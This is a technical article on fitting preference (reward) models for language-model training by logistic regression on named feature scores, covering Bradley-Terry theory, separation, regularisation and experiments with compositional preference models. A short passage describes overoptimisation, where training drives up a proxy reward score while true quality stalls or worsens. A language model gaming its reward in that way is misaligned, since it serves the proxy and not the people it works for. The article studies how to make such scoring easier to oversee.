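# Logistic regression on feature scores as a model of human preference, and the limits of a weighted sum

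## Preference data, feature scores and the weighted sum

A preference model gives each of a language model's answers a number, and developers fit it so that the answers people prefer get higher numbers. Many papers call it a reward model because it usually supplies the reward when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Most preference models are large neural networks, so an overseer comparing two answers sees their scores but not the reasons for them. A simpler design scores each answer on a few named qualities, such as factuality or detail, and takes a weighted sum of those scores. Logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur, can learn the weights from a record of people's choices.

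### Comparing instead of rating

Preference data consists of pairwise judgements, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid contractor, a chatbot user or another language model. Some interfaces also record the strength of the preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. The developers who used the eight-point scale reduced its ratings to wins and losses before fitting their model. All of these judgements are relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong.

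The method is much older than language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment in 1927, which assumes that each item has a hidden quality and that people's choices are noisy measurements of it. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) lists later uses, including product testing, the study of social hierarchies, and school marking, where teachers pick the better of two pieces of work instead of grading each against a marking scheme.

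People asked to mark items out of five use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of items to which an annotator gave a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%, so a 3 did not mean the same thing from all of them. A strict marker and a lenient one can still agree about every pair, because a comparison records only which item each prefers. The annotators in that study agreed moderately more closely with the group's ranking when they compared pairs than when they gave marks.

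People's direct comparisons can be more reliable than an ordering derived from their scores, even though two scores should contain all the information in a comparison and more. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this on seven tasks, giving each to 100 online workers, some of whom entered numbers while the rest chose between pairs. On every task, comparing was faster, and the direct comparisons were more reliable than the ordering derived from the numbers. For distances between cities, the numbers gave the wrong order 46% of the time and the direct comparisons 17%. Advertising taglines have no true order, so the researchers measured disagreement between workers instead, which was 31% for the numbers and only slightly lower, 29%, for the comparisons. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first rating each one,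 but use a different process that works better.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and gave much the same reason for collecting comparisons: people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. *QuRating* (2024) points out that comparisons are also easier to check, since a second annotator can usually confirm that one text is better than another, but it is hard to establish that a text deserved a 7 and not a 6.

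Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so a developer needs more comparisons than ratings, and Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough to make up for this. The two formats can also yield different preferences. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, singly in one condition and side by side in another, and the preferences implied by the two sets of scores were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings. If that is right, weights fitted to comparisons describe what people notice when they see two answers together, which may not be what they would value in an answer read alone.

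### What a preference model is for

Reinforcement learning needs feedback on a very large number of attempts. Christiano and colleagues said it requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to watch, so they fitted a model to a limited set of human judgements and used the model to give feedback in the person's place. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same method to language models. Developers first train a model that can respond to a user's questions, then collect pairwise judgements and fit a preference model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

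RLHF became well known through ChatGPT, but it is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Preference models are for tasks where a program can't do this. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where people can at least say which poem they like.

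The other main use of a preference model is to rank finished responses. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. The language model does not change, and a larger n selects more strongly for a high score.

Training or selection can raise the preference model's score so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse, which is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target, because the preference model is an imperfect proxy for what people want.

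An overseer would therefore like to know what determines the score, which is difficult to find out with a standard preference model. To build one, developers take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and fine-tune the result on pairwise judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses reward models with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, none of which has a name like "accuracy" or "tone". If such a model scores a long, confident answer higher than a short one, the cause might be the extra information, the length or the confidence, and the single number doesn't show which. This is a practical concern, as Lambert warns that preference data often carry biases towards verbosity, particular formatting and agreement with the user. Researchers have tried to interpret finished models from outside,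 as in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). Another approach is to build the model out of readable parts.

### Feature scores and their sum

A feature score is a number for one named aspect of a response. The extractor is the language model or program that produces these scores, and the aggregator is the rule that combines them into one overall score. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used a prompted language model as the extractor, asking it about each feature separately, and fitted the aggregator with logistic regression. They did this partly to make oversight easier, because "is this text easy to read?" is easier than "is this text preferable?" for a language model to answer and for a person to check. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues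 (2025) likewise split the reward into concepts that people can understand.

The simplest aggregator is a weighted sum. With feature scores f₁, f₂, f₃ and weights w₁, w₂, w₃, the overall score is

S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

In an invented example, two responses answer the question "Why is the sky blue?" Response A correctly explains in two sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B takes several paragraphs, also explains sunsets, and wrongly adds that some of the blue is a reflection of the sea. An extractor scores both from 0 to 10 on correctness, detail and readability, which have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15.

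| Feature | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead, times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 9 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Detail | 0.2 | 4 | 8 | −0.8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 6 | +0.3 |
| Weighted sum | | 6.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |

A wins by one point. As the last column shows, it gains 1.5 points for accuracy, loses 0.8 for brevity, and gains 0.3 for plainer prose. An overseer who thinks the model undervalues detail can question the weight on detail. One who thinks B's mistake should have scored 3 instead of 6 can dispute the extractor's score and leave the weights alone.

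The extractor rates each response by itself, which the human judges did not have to do. This is less of a problem for one extractor with fixed instructions than for many raters with private scales. If the extractor marks everything two points too high, the excess cancels when the aggregator compares two responses, but random error does not cancel. *QuRating* tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on writing style and found that its verdicts matched human judgements better when it compared documents than when it rated them singly (a rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.61). The gap may be smaller for newer models, but feature scores still contain some error.

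### From a score difference to a probability

People disagree, and the same person may choose differently on another day. A lead of one point should therefore make A the likely choice without making it certain. The usual way to turn a lead into a probability is the sigmoid, also called the logistic function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z is the score of A minus the score of B, and σ(z) is the probability that a judge prefers A. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues note that chess uses a similar method, in which the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate how likely the stronger one is to win.

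Taking the log-odds of a probability given by the sigmoid recovers the score difference z. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If A has a 73% chance, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so z is about 1.

| Score difference (log-odds) | Odds for A | Probability that a judge prefers A |
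|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The same increase in score can change the probability by different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7. The contributions of the features (+1.5, −0.8 and +0.3 in the blue sky example) therefore add up on the log-odds scale, and the number of percentage points that correctness adds depends on how close the comparison already was.

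The formula contains only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would leave every probability unchanged. Lambert makes this point about preference models in general. A score of 6.5 is therefore meaningful only relative to another response's score, as expected in a model trained only on comparisons. It does not show whether a response is "good" or "acceptable".

### Two questions about the sum

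A feature's weight depends on the scale used to score it, as well as on how much judges care about it. In the example, correctness has a weight of 0.5 and detail has a weight of 0.2. If the extractor scored detail from 0 to 100, detail would need a weight of 0.02 to produce the same totals, even though the judges' preferences had not changed. The ratio of the two weights therefore doesn't show that judges care two and a half times as much about correctness as about detail. How far an overseer can trust a weight also depends on whether the features overlap, as detail and length do, and on whether the extractor measures what it is meant to. Its "correctness" score, for example, may actually track how confident an answer sounds.

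A weighted sum cannot express some preferences, whatever its weights. Suppose somebody rewrites response B so that it earns full marks for detail and readability but keeps its mistake about the sea. Its total rises to 6.5, and the model predicts that judges will split evenly between it and the correct answer. They might, but some judges may value detail in a true explanation and think that it makes a false one worse, because a detailed falsehood is more persuasive. For these judges, the weight on detail would have to be positive for true explanations and negative for false ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a sum with one fixed weight per feature cannot represent it.

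## How pairwise judgements train the weights

A developer fits the weights by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. This requires a formula for the probability of each choice. The formula uses the sigmoid function and follows from a simple account of how a judge chooses. Below, r(A) is the list of response A's feature scores, λ (lambda) is the list of weights, and λ·r(A) is the weighted sum of the scores.

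### A judge with a noisy opinion

Suppose that a judge's liking for a response has two parts. One part is the weighted sum λ·r(A). The other, written ε, covers everything that the features leave out, such as the judge's mood or a phrase that happened to please. Economists call the total the response's utility:

U(A) = λ·r(A) + ε_A and U(B) = λ·r(B) + ε_B

The judge picks the response with the higher utility. Even if the judge chooses without any randomness, the choice looks random to somebody who can see the feature scores but not ε. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of statistical models of choice, points out that the same mathematics also describes one judge whose tastes vary from day to day, and many judges with fixed but different tastes.

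The usual choice of probability distribution for ε is the Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a long right tail. The probability that a Gumbel variable is at most x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). The Gumbel distribution approximates the distribution of the largest of many independent random quantities. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how the statisticians Thompson and Singh used this fact in 1967 to give the model a psychological basis. The noise in a sensation is usually close to Gumbel if the sensation reflects the strongest of many small stimuli, and close to the normal distribution, which Louis Thurstone had assumed in the 1920s, if it reflects their average.

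Let z = λ·(r(A) − r(B)) be A's lead in the weighted sum. The judge prefers A when ε_B is less than ε_A + z. If ε_A takes the value x, this happens with probability exp(−e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ᶻ⁾). Averaging over all values of x, each in proportion to its Gumbel density e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ), gives

P(A preferred) = ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ) exp(−e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ᶻ⁾) dx = ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−(1 + e⁻ᶻ) e⁻ˣ) dx

The substitution t = e⁻ˣ turns this into the integral of exp(−(1 + e⁻ᶻ) t) from zero to infinity, so

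P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) = σ(λ·(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the sigmoid of the score difference.

The Gumbel assumption matters less than the derivation suggests. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024) show in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* that a mirror-image Gumbel distribution, with its long tail to the left, gives exactly the same probabilities for two options, so no number of pairwise judgements could distinguish the two distributions. Normal noise gives a slightly different curve, but the fitted models are usually very similar. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty derivations of the same formula, several of which don't assume hidden noise.

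The shape of the noise matters when people choose among more than two options. Carson and colleagues imagine shoppers choosing among five running shoes with known average appeal. With Gumbel noise, the most appealing shoe takes 43.7% of the market and the least appealing 7.6%. With the mirror image of that noise distribution, the shares are 52.7% and 3.2%. A developer who fits weights to pairwise judgements and then predicts which of five responses a user would pick therefore relies on an assumption about the noise that those judgements cannot be used to test.

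### The Bradley–Terry model and conditional logit

Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. *Rank analysis of incomplete block designs* (Bradley and Terry, 1952) presented it independently of the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who had published it in 1928 for rating chess players. In its original form, each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). If each item's strength is e raised to the power of its score, this probability is the sigmoid of item i's score minus item j's.

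The original model gives every item its own strength. This works for a chess league, where the same players meet repeatedly, but is of little use for language models, because almost every response is new and has no record of wins. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* entry, A. Springall formulated a version in which the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of its measured properties, or features. A developer then has to estimate only one weight per feature, and can score a response that no judge has seen.

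Economists reached the same model by studying consumer choice. The standard reference is McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Conditional logit describes choices among options with different measured attributes, such as the price and journey time of a bus and a car. With two options, it is logistic regression on the differences between their attributes, which is how Go and colleagues fitted their aggregator.

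### What the subtraction removes

The formula uses only the difference r(A) − r(B), so anything that the two responses share has no effect. Suppose a developer adds a feature for whether the prompt is a mathematics question. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they always get the same value for this feature, and its weight can be any number without changing the predictions.

The type of prompt may still affect what judges want. Correctness could matter more for a mathematics question than for a poem. To represent this, the developer can multiply a property of the prompt by a feature of the response. If m = 1 for mathematics prompts and 0 otherwise, the product m × correctness differs between the two responses when the prompt is mathematical and their correctness differs. The product's weight is the extra value of correctness on mathematics prompts. Carson and colleagues describe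 the same method for facts about the person choosing, such as income, which also don't vary between the options. Such products let a feature's weight depend on the prompt, but they make the model somewhat harder to interpret.

The judgements cannot determine a feature's weight if the feature never differs within a pair, or if its difference is always the same weighted sum of the other features' differences. For a model in which every item has its own strength and the comparisons also have measured properties, *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) states the general condition that no column in the data table may be a weighted sum of the others. A developer therefore cannot give every response its own free strength and also estimate weights for the response's features, because the strengths could account for anything the features explain.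 The feature model avoids this problem by leaving out the free strengths, so anything that makes a response good but isn't among its feature scores counts as noise.

### The order of the responses

People may favour a response because they saw it first. Taste tests have the same problem, and in sport the counterpart is home advantage. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe an extension from 1977, by Davidson and Beaver, that multiplies the first item's strength by a constant. In logistic regression this constant becomes an intercept b, a number added to the score difference:

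P(first response preferred) = σ(b + λ·(r(first) − r(second)))

If judges pick the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and b is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Fitting sets b so that the expected number of wins for the first position equals the observed number. Because b is a single intercept, it gives every pair the same bias. If the bias grows with prompt length, the developer can add the product of prompt length and position as a feature. This feature does not cancel between the two responses because their positions differ.

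Preference datasets often list the preferred response first, whatever order the judge saw. Go and colleagues write their data this way. Every row then has the same outcome, "first response preferred", so raising the intercept b improves the fit for all of them. The intercept grows without limit, and the model can predict every row without using the features. To prevent this, the developer can either put the two responses in random order, reversing the outcome whenever they swap, or leave out the intercept, as Go and colleagues' formula does. Without an intercept the order makes no difference, since swapping the responses reverses both the score difference and the outcome.

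Neither remedy measures order bias, which requires a dataset that records which response the judge saw first. Randomly shuffling the responses afterwards would leave an intercept near zero even if the judges were strongly biased. If the judge is a language model, the developer can present each pair in both orders and average the results, as Go and colleagues did when they used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare responses.

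### Descending to the best weights

For each judgement i, let dᵢ be the feature scores of the preferred response minus those of the other. The model gives the judge's actual choice a probability of σ(λ·dᵢ). If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so developers take logarithms, reverse the sign and average over the N judgements. The result is the log-loss:

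L(λ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(λ·dᵢ)

If the model gave a 90% chance to the choice a person made, the loss for that choice is 0.11. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore raise the average loss the most. Standard preference models use the same loss with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) uses it for a hybrid model that combines a neural network's representation of the text with four measured features, including length and toxicity.

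The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight:

∇L(λ) = −(1/N) Σ (1 − σ(λ·dᵢ)) dᵢ

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a short distance against the gradient. Each judgement moves the weights in the direction of its difference dᵢ, in proportion to the probability that the model assigned to the wrong outcome. A judgement that the model already predicts with 99% confidence therefore has almost no effect on the weights.

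An invented dataset of three judgements illustrates the first training step. Each judgement compares two responses scored on correctness and detail. In the second, the judge preferred a response that was half a point less correct but a full point more detailed. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives every choice a 50% chance, and the first update multiplies each feature difference by one half.

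| Judgement | Difference (correctness, detail) | Pull at λ = (0, 0) | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) | 57% |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.25, 0.5) | 49% |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 54% |
| Average pull | | (0.25, 0.083) | |

With a step size of 1, the new weights are the average pull, (0.25, 0.083), and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.628. Correctness gets the larger weight because its differences add up to 1.5 over the three judgements, compared with 0.5 for detail. The model now gets the second judgement slightly wrong, so that judgement has the largest pull on the next step.

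Descent on this loss can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point, because the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. The score difference λ·dᵢ is linear in the weights, and the function −log σ(z) curves upwards everywhere because its second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is always positive. Each judgement therefore adds a convex term, and a sum of convex terms is convex. If the differences dᵢ vary in every direction, the loss is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. A neural network's loss is not guaranteed to be convex, because its scores are not linear in its parameters.

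McFadden notes that the curvature depends on the options and the weights but not on which option people chose. Reversing a judgement changes the sign of dᵢ, but the sign cancels out in the second derivatives. This well-behaved shape allowed economists to fit such models on the computers of the 1960s, and McFadden wrote a program to do so in 1965.

The pulls balance at the minimum of the loss. In the original Bradley–Terry model, this means each team's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In a model with features, it means the fitted model reproduces the chosen responses' average score on each feature, such as correctness or detail. The condition applies to the dataset as a whole, so a model can meet it exactly and still mispredict particular kinds of pair.

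### When the weights have no finite value

The loss on the three judgements above has no minimum. The weights (1, 0.75) give the preferred response a lead of 1.375 in the first pair and 0.25 in each of the others, so the model predicts all three judgements correctly. Doubling both weights doubles every lead and brings the predicted probability of each judgement closer to 100%. The loss is 0.46 at (1, 0.75) and 0.05 at (10, 7.5), and it keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, without reaching it.

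Statisticians call this complete separation, meaning that some set of weights scores the preferred response higher in every pair. Butler and Whelan apply Albert and Anderson's 1984 classification, which also includes quasi-complete separation and overlap. Under quasi-complete separation, some set of weights scores the preferred response higher in at least one pair and ties the two responses in all the others. If neither kind of separation holds, the data overlap, and the best weights are finite.

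Quasi-complete separation is the more likely kind in a large preference dataset, because a single rare feature can cause it. Suppose only twelve pairs in 20,000 contain a response with an insult, and the insulting response loses every time. Making the weight on insults more negative always improves the fit for those twelve pairs and doesn't affect the rest, so that weight has no finite best value, though the others do. Software often gives little warning of this. Butler and Whelan observe that fitting procedures converge slowly or not at all in such cases, and that when a program reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that no finite estimate exists. The weight the program reports then depends on when it stopped.

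Disagreement among judges limits how large the weights can become. Suppose a fourth judge faces a pair like the first and chooses the other way, giving a difference of (−1, −0.5). No weights can now predict every judgement correctly, and large weights would produce a very large loss on one of the two opposed judgements. The total loss is lowest at weights of about (0.32, 0.06).

The other remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. An L2 penalty is a multiple of the sum of squared weights, (α/2) Σ λₖ², and an L1 penalty is a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, α Σ |λₖ|. The table gives the results of both for the example.

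| Judgements | Penalty | Weights (correctness, detail) |
|---|---|---|
| First three | None | No finite values |
| All four | None | (0.32, 0.06) |
| First three | L2, α = 0.1 | (1.12, 0.64) |
| First three | L2, α = 1 | (0.22, 0.09) |
| First three | L1, α = 0.2 | (0.27, 0) |

The L1 penalty set the weight on detail to exactly zero, whereas the L2 penalty only made it smaller. The slope of an L2 penalty is proportional to the weight, so it shrinks as the weight approaches zero, and even a small gradient from the data keeps the weight from reaching zero. The slope of an L1 penalty stays the same however small the weight is. In the example, moving the weight on detail away from zero would lower the loss at a rate of about 0.11 per unit but raise the penalty at a rate of 0.2, so the weight stays at zero. L1 is useful to a developer who wants a short list of features, but when two features measure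 nearly the same thing, it may drop one of them because of chance variation in the data.

Penalties also make the fit depend on each feature's units. A feature scored from 0 to 100 needs only a small weight, so the penalty barely affects it, while the same feature scored from 0 to 1 needs a weight 100 times larger and is penalised much more. Developers therefore standardise the scores before fitting. Go and colleagues rescaled every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the training data. The averages cancel when one response's scores are subtracted from the other's, so only the change of scale affects the fit.

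They added a penalty to select the most important features, and set its strength by five-fold cross-validation. For each candidate strength, they fitted the model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating until each fifth had served as the test. They then chose the strength with the best average result. A penalty that is too weak lets the weights fit noise in the data, while one that is too strong pushes every prediction towards 50%.

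The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side, which Butler and Whelan consider workable for estimating strengths but not probabilities. Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model treats a tie as a third outcome, whose probability is highest when the two items are equally strong. Under this model, the judgements that aren't ties still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer who discards the ties loses information but doesn't bias the weights.

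### One score for each response

The model's first assumption about judges is that a single number can represent how good each response is. Since the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between two scores, the log-odds for A over C must equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both log-odds are about 1, so the log-odds for A over C must be about 2 and the probability about 88%. Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent form, the product rule, under which the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" has the same probability as its reverse.

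If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, their preferences break the rule, because the product is 0.216 in one direction of the cycle and 0.064 in the other. With equal numbers of judgements on the three pairs, the model fits best when it gives all three responses the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the judges had no preferences.

The psychologist Amos Tversky produced such cycles in a 1969 experiment. He offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and slightly better odds than the one before. Some participants chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, where the odds looked almost the same, but chose the better odds between the first and last. A judge of chatbot responses could produce the same kind of cycle by overlooking small differences in accuracy but not large ones.

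Cycles can also arise in a group whose members are each perfectly consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. McFadden's survey covers populations of this type, in which each judge follows a fixed ranking, and they are consistent with the general form of random utility. The Bradley–Terry model excludes them because it also assumes that the noise in each response's utility is independent of the noise in the others.

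To test whether preferences contain cycles, a developer needs judgements on all three pairs from sets of three responses to the same prompt. A dataset with one pair per prompt cannot contain a cycle, so a good fit to such data is no evidence that cycles are absent. A standard preference model assumes there are no cycles, just as a weighted sum does. Some recent preference models can represent cycles because they take both responses as input and output a probability for the pair. However, they don't give each response its own score, which best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning usually require.

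### Equal noise in every comparison

The derivation gave every response noise of the same size. If the noise is s times as large, the probability becomes σ(λ·(r(A) − r(B)) / s), and doubling both λ and s leaves it unchanged. The data therefore determine only the weights divided by the noise. In *Choice with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire makes the same point with a scale parameter that is larger when noise is smaller. The data identify only the product of this parameter and each weight. Lecture slides from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, explain that this is because multiplying all utilities by the same positive number multiplies the noise too, but never changes which option is best. The scale is usually fixed at 1, which only sets the units.

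Two groups of judges with the same priorities can yield different weights. If one group works carefully and the other hurriedly, the careful group's choices are more predictable, so its weights are all larger by the same factor and the ratios between them don't change. Comparing the sizes of weights across datasets is therefore one way to misread them.

The convention does no harm if the noise is the same throughout a dataset. If the noise varies and the model ignores this, the coefficients are distorted, according to *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides from NYU Stern. One remedy described in the slides is to let the size of the noise depend on known facts about the person choosing, such as age or income. For preference data, the equivalent facts might be an annotator's training or time spent on the pair.

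The noise may also depend on the pair. McFadden's example is a choice between a bicycle and a pony. People's tastes for animals and machines differ widely, so their choices vary a great deal. When people compare two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, most of their tastes about bicycles apply equally to both and cancel out. In McFadden's formula for judges with varying tastes, the variance of the utility difference has a constant part and a part that grows with the square of each difference in attributes. By the same reasoning, judges should be more consistent about two drafts of one explanation, one of which contains an error, than about an explanation and a joke. A logistic regression that uses one noise level for both pairs will tend to be underconfident about the drafts and overconfident about the explanation and the joke. Developers can check for this by grouping the pairs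 by similarity and comparing predicted with actual choices in each group.

Some methods don't assume a particular shape for the noise. McFadden describes one by the economist Charles Manski, which searches for the weights that put the most pairs in the right order. Its loss isn't convex, so the weights are harder to compute, and it doesn't estimate probabilities.

### Independent judgements

Multiplying the probabilities of the judgements is correct only if the judgements are independent, given the feature scores. Preference data often violate this condition. One annotator may judge hundreds of pairs and bring the same tastes to all of them. A response may also appear in several pairs, and any strength that the features don't measure affects all of those comparisons. Similarly, an annotator's ranking of four responses yields six pairs that are not independent of one another.

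If somebody duplicates every row of a dataset, the average log-loss and the unpenalised weights stay the same. However, the usual formula treats the sample as twice as large and gives standard errors that are smaller by a factor of 1.4. Partial repetition has a milder effect of the same kind, so the weights look more certain than they are. Uneven repetition can also shift the weights themselves, because an annotator who supplies a tenth of the judgements has a tenth of the influence on the loss.

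Cross-validation is also less reliable when pairs from one annotator fall into both the training and the test parts. The test score then partly reflects how well the model has learned that person's tastes, and the penalty chosen from it may be too weak for new annotators. Keeping all of an annotator's pairs in the same part avoids this, and the same precaution applies to all the pairs from one prompt.

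## Compositional preference models: the method and its experiments

Go and colleagues presented their version of this regression, the "compositional preference model", at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They tested it against a standard preference model built from the same language model and trained on the same judgements. The comparison shows fairly directly what a developer gains or loses by replacing a fine-tuned network with a weighted sum of named features.

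### Thirteen questions about each response

Go and colleagues wrote the list of features by hand. Eight are merits: helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability and sufficient detail. The other five are faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, ignoring the user's context and ignoring their individual preferences.

The extractor receives one prompt per feature, containing the user's message, the response and a question, such as whether the response is factually correct. It must answer with only a number from 1 to 10. Each prompt describes both ends of its scale, so for factuality a 1 means "egregiously incorrect" and a 10 means "fully correct". Features named after faults are also scored from bad to good, so a response with no bias gets a 10 for "biased". A positive weight on "biased" therefore means that judges preferred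 unbiased responses, though a reader could easily take it to mean the opposite.

Go and colleagues used the extractor's most probable answer so that the same response would always get the same score. They added the response's length as a fourteenth feature because it helped on one of their two datasets.

With separate prompts, the extractor scores readability without access to its factuality score. It can still give a fluent response high marks on every feature, and the feature scores were mostly positively correlated. Separate prompts also require many more calls. Scoring both responses in 20,000 pairs on 13 features takes 520,000 calls to the extractor, while a standard model would need only 40,000.

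### From separate marks to one score

The aggregator is the penalised logistic regression described above, fitted to differences in standardised scores. Go and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the type of penalty (L1 or L2) and its strength.

The score of a single response is the weighted sum of its standardised feature scores. Standardising sets each feature's average to zero, so the score compares the response with an imaginary one that is average on every feature. A positive score means that the response is better than the average training response, which may have been poor.

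One of the paper's examples gives two answers to a question about what a person can create with Java, a programming language. One answer is a sentence saying that people use Java to create applications, and the other is the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5 produced the scores in the table. The last column shows them converted back into marks out of ten, based on the spacing between the published values.

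| Feature | Full sentence | "Robots" | Difference | Difference in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Readability | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Factuality | 1.69 | −0.57 | 2.26 | 8 |
| Considers the context | 2.12 | −0.24 | 2.36 | 5 |

The two answers tie on readability, so it contributes nothing to this comparison, whatever its weight. After standardising, a five-mark lead on context is slightly larger than an eight-mark lead on factuality, because the extractor's marks for context vary less across the training data.

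Scores like these also let an overseer catch the extractor's mistakes. In another example, the question is why Lucifer is called the "morning star", and one response is that it is the brightest star in the sky. The morning star is the planet Venus, but GPT-3.5 gave this response a factuality score of 0.84, or 7 out of 10. An overseer who notices the error can correct that one score and see how the total changes.

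### The comparison with a standard model

Go and colleagues took 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains chatbot responses and people's judgements of which is more helpful or less harmful. SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, contains replies that people wrote to Reddit posts. Each sampled conversation had one user message and one response.

One compositional model used GPT-3.5 as the extractor, and another used Flan-T5-XL, an open Google model with 3 billion parameters. The standard model was also Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned on the same comparisons. The Flan-T5 version is therefore the fair test of the method, because it differs from the standard model only in asking the language model questions instead of fine-tuning it. The GPT-3.5 version also benefits from a stronger language model.

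For best-of-n sampling, a smaller model, Flan-T5-Large (780 million parameters), generated 256 responses to each of 100 prompts that the preference models had not seen. It could produce answers such as "Robots". Go and colleagues ran the GPT-3.5 version only up to n = 16 because of the computation required.

### Agreement between models fitted to different judgements

If a preference model has learned what judges want, a second model of the same kind, trained on different judgements, should give similar scores. Go and colleagues fitted two copies of each model, A and B, to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used A to pick the best of n responses, then measured how far A's score for the pick exceeded B's.

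Selecting by A's score favours responses that A overrates, so a gap is likely, and it should widen as n grows. Suppose A's scores have a variance of 1, and a share v of that comes from accidents of A's training data. If the selected response scores s under A, its expected score under B is (1 − v)s, so the expected gap is v × s. For normally distributed scores, the best of 16 averages about 1.8 and the best of 256 about 2.8. The gap therefore grows from 0.35 to 0.57 if v is 0.2, but stays below 0.03 if v is 0.01.

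Both compositional models had much smaller gaps than the standard model, and the Flan-T5 version's gap stayed small even at n = 256. Go and colleagues then varied the training data from 100 to 10,000 comparisons. The compositional models gave consistent scores with more than about 500 comparisons, while the standard models' scores agreed poorly, especially with little data.

Statisticians explain this kind of result by dividing a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because the true rule lies outside the class of models being fitted. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the model to one particular sample instead of another. A model with few weights has little variance, because each weight averages over the whole dataset.

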